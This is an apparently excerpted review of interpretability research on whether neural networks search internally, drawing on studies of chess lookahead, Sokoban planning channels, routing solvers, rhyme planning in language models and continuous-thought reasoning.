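*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens are important for producing the answer and that people can sometimes read them as logical steps, but that they don't faithfully explain the computation. These claims are compatible if the text works as storage. A model may write a number because a later pass needs it, even if the surrounding sentence doesn't describe how the network obtained the number or will use it.

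A model can use its written reasoning as storage without searching, for example to keep the partial sums of a long addition. The reasoning can also matter because it contains a helpful association, as in the retrieval account, or the answer itself. To test for written search, researchers have to edit the record of what the model has tried, for example by deleting the rejection of an option. As a control, they can delete an equally long passage about something else. A model that relies on the record to search would try the rejected option again, but its final answer may not change if it quickly finds the same contradiction.

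A model may search internally even when its answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning. Suppose it solves a small graph problem before it writes a word, and no edit to its trace changes the answer. It may have recognised a familiar pattern, or it may have merged paths within its layers, as the small networks trained by Saparov and colleagues did. In both cases, it would give the same answer wherever researchers cut the trace short and forced it to answer. To distinguish the two, researchers could increase the lookahead while keeping the length and wording of the problem the same. A model that searches internally should keep answering correctly up to the limit set by its layers. Beyond that limit, its early answers should be wrong and improve only as the text supplies the missing steps.

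## Evidence of search inside the network

If a model searches before it writes, its activations should represent options it has not yet mentioned and something about where each one leads. Researchers use a probe to check whether the activations contain information about a later step, then use activation patching to check whether the network uses that information.

A network can pass both tests without searching. Suppose a chess network has learned that a certain knight sacrifice goes with a rook check two turns later. When it recognises the pattern, it may represent both moves and use the second to support the first. A probe would find the rook move, and replacing the activations that represent it would make the network less likely to choose the knight move, even though the network had considered no other moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues,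 2025) lists four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of where each action leads, a rule for choosing which states to explore, and a way to choose among the resulting plans. Evidence of search therefore has to show that the network represents future steps, generates at least two options, compares their consequences and discards the worse one.

### Lookahead in a chess network

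The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning line and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. For each puzzle, the researchers changed one detail of the board in a way that altered Leela's move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied Leela's activations for one square from its run on the changed board into its run on the original.

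The destination of the later move had an unusually large effect. Patching that square (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of only 0.55.

Information about the later move reaches the earlier one partly through a single attention head in layer 12. Setting the head's connection from h4 to g6 to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing its other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves, and seem to compute what a piece could do from its new square. A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network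 with random weights, so most of the probe's accuracy depended on what the network had learned.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead on hard puzzles it solves, but not yet evidence that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares lines.

Cruz studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good lines roughly equal probability. Damaging the activations for a player's second move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. So both lines, including their later moves, influenced the output. The network may compare the lines only at the last stage, where the probabilities must sum to 1 and lowering one move's probability raises the others. Even so, evaluating two lines by their later moves and choosing the better one would be a very small search, unless the network recognised both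 lines as familiar patterns, which Cruz could not rule out.

The evidence is also incomplete for the opponent's replies, which a chess program's search depends on. Probes could partly read the replies from the activations, but patching the activations on their squares had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may matter little here because they are usually obvious.

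### Correct lookahead and a wrong answer

Lookahead can also succeed without determining the network's final move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, researchers passed the activations after each layer straight to Leela's output stage to see what the network would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, but the final output was a different move. Using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that the network solved.

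The lookahead mechanism was active in the forgotten puzzles. Probes read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and patching showed a similar pattern with somewhat smaller effects. In one puzzle, cutting the connection in layer 12 lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the network was using the lookahead information even though something else outweighed it.

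The researchers attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% require a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers gave the network the positions after each move, its estimate of the winning chances favoured the correct move 97.0% of the time. A program that looked one move ahead and used these estimates would have avoided nearly all the mistakes.

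To test the explanation, the researchers shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, a similar shift raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than shifts in random directions produced. But the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in this set that no layer had previously solved, so the shift may make sacrifices more attractive in general as well as uncover solutions the network had already found. The evidence that the network was looking ahead is stronger than the evidence that caution alone suppressed its lookahead.

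The forgotten puzzles also show a limit of patching, because a mechanism can have a large, measurable effect on an answer's probability even when the network outputs a different answer. To learn whether the mechanism decides the output, researchers need cases in which it favors one answer and the rest of the network favors another.

### Planning ahead and sweeping round

Networks that plan delivery routes show a direct contrast between lookahead and a learned heuristic. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian et al., 2026) compares three transformers that look for the shortest tour through a set of points. All three build the tour one point at a time and never revise it.

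The researchers trained probes to predict which point the network itself would add several steps later. For a network called LEHD, the probes predicted the point two steps ahead correctly about 80% of the time, and they were still useful four or five steps ahead. For the other two networks, AM and POMO, accuracy dropped sharply after the next point.

They then tested whether LEHD uses this information. They took the point LEHD ranked second for the next step, worked out the tour that would follow, and strengthened the activations for later points on that tour. This shifted LEHD's output towards the second-ranked point, although the activations of the two top-ranked points had not been altered. Random changes, or changes to points much further along, did not change its output. Information about later steps of an alternative can therefore affect the choice of the next point, as we would expect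 in an internal search. But the researchers supplied that information, so the experiment does not show that LEHD normally computes that far ahead for its second-ranked point.

AM and POMO follow a fixed geometric pattern. POMO moves clockwise around its starting point and AM moves anticlockwise, and both alternate between outer and inner points. Replacing the starting point's activations with those of a point in nearly the opposite direction tended to make LEHD visit the remaining points in reverse, but hardly changed POMO's order. The fixed pattern works adequately on evenly scattered points, which the networks were trained on. AM and POMO still follow it on clustered points, where it forces unnecessary jumps between clusters.

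### A learned planning algorithm in Sokoban

The fullest account of a learned search comes from Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Taufeeque and colleagues examined a recurrent network, not a language model, trained by reinforcement learning to play on ten-by-ten boards. The network runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

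Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the 96 channels record planned movements, and called them path channels. A high value at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will be pushed right.

The network builds its plan from both ends. Some weights start short path segments at the boxes and targets, and others extend them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which stop a segment from growing and can travel back along it. In one level, a segment growing back from the target passed a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative value spread back to the junction and weakened the direction chosen first, so the segment grew in the other direction and met the one coming from the box.

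Taufeeque and colleagues altered each part of this process to see whether the plan depended on it.

| Part of the search | How the network does it | Effect of altering it |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the plan | Path channels keep their values between steps | Erasing the stored values cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels |
| Abandoning a failed route | Negative values spread back from obstacles | Making the values at the wall positive left the network with a route through the wall |
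| Choosing between routes | Channels for different directions suppress one another | Cutting the connections between two directions left both routes active |

There are more path channels than other channels, so the researchers also erased just 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

They also used their account to help the network solve a larger board. The original network has trouble keeping long paths stable on boards much larger than those it trained on. They replaced its output stage, which accepts only boards of the original size, with a small probe. When they then multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. This is only one level, but someone who had misunderstood the algorithm would have had little reason to expect that changing these weights would help.

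The network meets the definition of search used here because it generates partial routes, abandons those that fail and resumes from an earlier choice. It learned to do this from rewards alone. However, its design makes search easier than it would be for a language model. Each square of the board has its own place in the activations, and the network applies the same weights repeatedly, so it can keep extending a plan. An ordinary language model receives the board as text and runs each of its layers once per token.

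### Rhymes in language models

The most-studied case of planning in language models is the rhyming couplet. Given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night". It could choose "night" before it starts the second line, or find a rhyme only when it reaches the end.

*What's the plan?* (2026) divides rhyme planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents the rhyme by the end of the first line. In backward planning, that representation shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. The study reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested backward planning by altering the internal features for a rhyme and checking how soon the new line departed from the original. The change affected the words before the rhyme more than ordinary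 randomness did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where the information is stored and whether models use it there. Their probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word. The table shows the results of patching all layers at once.

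| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. In this model, the influence moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads carry most of it. The other models seem to retrieve the rhyme from the last word whenever they need it. The probe found the information at their line breaks too, perhaps because the line break attends to the word before it and copies some of its content, but these models didn't use it. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for patching, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is very large. They also cite Lindsey and colleagues, who found planning at the line break in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

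Patching the last word of the first line says little about planning, because it changes the word that the model has to rhyme with. Patching the line break is better evidence, because it shows that the model has prepared something in advance. But a model can choose a target early without searching. It may pick "night" because it associates that word with "fright", then write towards it without considering "light". Finding several candidate rhymes in the activations would not show search either, unless the model also worked out whether a sensible line could end in each one and dropped those that failed. Researchers could test this with first lines whose most obvious rhyme leads to a nonsensical second line, and check whether the model replaces that rhyme internally before it writes the first word of the second line.

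### Breadth-first search in continuous thoughts

When an ordinary language model reduces its output to one token, the next input loses most of what the activations held about other options. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that avoids this reduction for part of the reasoning by feeding the network's final activations directly back in as its next input, called a "continuous thought". One such thought could hold several possible next steps, and they proposed that a series of them carries out breadth-first search.

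Theory supports the possibility that networks search internally. Zhu and colleagues (2025) described a two-layer transformer that uses continuous thoughts to find which nodes of a graph are reachable. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training could produce such a network. In one experiment, training rewarded the network for naming any node that a breadth-first search would reach for the first time at that step. The network then answered 99.0% of test questions correctly and favoured edges on the frontier of the search over other edges. Because this reward builds breadth-first search into the training, the result shows that a network can learn the method but not that it would do so without that reward.

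Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether trained models need their continuous thoughts. Their questions list facts about invented categories, such as "every dax is both a wug and a zug" and "all wugs are blickets", then ask, for example, whether Rex, a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. Removing the thoughts from four small pretrained models further trained with Coconut lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without them. GPT-2's thoughts favoured the final answer from the start, whereas a version that wrote out its steps favoured the next item on the path until the last step.

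Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the models find the answer in one pass and then copy it from thought to thought. They call this a shortcut, but it isn't necessarily shallow, since the network might have merged paths within its layers, as the small graph networks did. The results are evidence against a search spread over several thoughts, but not against a search within a single pass.

Networks trained from the start with continuous thoughts behaved differently. Without its thoughts, a two-layer network's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, and its thoughts gave weight to both the correct next node and its wrong neighbours. The drop may overstate how much reasoning the thoughts contained, because the network was trained to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. Without any thoughts, it may have named an early node instead of guessing the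 answer. The weight on wrong neighbours could also reflect uncertainty about the next step rather than search. A breadth-first search would explore those neighbours, so the nodes they lead to should appear in the following thought.

Large pretrained models show less sign of parallel exploration. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested QwQ-32B with a method that feeds the model a weighted mixture of possible tokens. Replacing a mixture with its most probable token barely changed the activations, partly because most mixtures were already close to a single token. Coconut's training can also teach a model to ignore its latent thoughts. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) found that such models tend to answer as soon as they reach the marker that ends the thoughts, whether or not they have reasoned enough.

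*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested the content of the thoughts more directly. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to play chess with four continuous thoughts replacing part of its written explanation, then used reinforcement learning to reward legal moves and, among those, good ones. The table gives the share of legal moves on 100 positions before and after reinforcement learning.

| Content of the four thought positions | Before | After |
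|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector, averaged over other boards | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of similar size | 48% | 60% |
| Positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Positions filled with padding | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The model played just as well when its thoughts were replaced with an average from other boards, which contains no information about the current position. Reinforcement learning improved the model's play without making it depend on what the thoughts contained. Replacing the thoughts with zeros (last row) hurt its play, but probably because the input was unlike any it had been trained on. A researcher who had tried only zeros would have wrongly concluded that the thoughts were essential.

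The experiment is good evidence that this model does not use its thoughts as a record of a search. It is weaker evidence about models that play well. At every stage of training, the model matched Stockfish's top choice in only 9 or 10% of positions, so it had little skill that a search could explain. Checking whether a move is legal also doesn't require looking far ahead.

### Telling search from a heuristic

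The strongest internal evidence for search would show that a failure several steps along one option causes the network to switch to another before it has written either. In the five-entity puzzle, giving E1 the value V3 and E2 the value V5 leads to a contradiction at E5. Suppose a language model has written E1 = V3 and is about to write E2 = V1. If researchers removed the activations that represent the contradiction but left those for E2's candidates alone, a model that searches should go back to considering V5. Researchers ran a test of this kind on the Sokoban network when they reversed the values at the wall. The language-model experiments described above are less specific because the rhyme studies change the goal, and the studies of continuous thoughts replace or remove whole thoughts.

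Finding only one component of a search is weaker evidence of search. For example, the experts that start a check in the gpt-oss models could be part of a search, or they could just check a heuristic's output.

The strongest evidence for a learned heuristic would be an internal measure of some surface feature that controls the model's choice regardless of the consequences. In the puzzle, this could be a count of how many facts mention each entity. Changing this internal count should change which entity the model fills first, even though the candidates are the same, while changing the representation of a later contradiction should have no effect. The model should also keep following the count on puzzles where it leads to a dead end, much as POMO keeps sweeping clockwise through clustered points.

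A probe that finds no future steps would be much weaker evidence that the network uses a heuristic, because the network may store those steps in a form the probe cannot read. Even in the Sokoban network, where each channel is a map of the board, many of the maps are shifted by a square or two, and Taufeeque and colleagues had to correct for this to line the plans up with the level.
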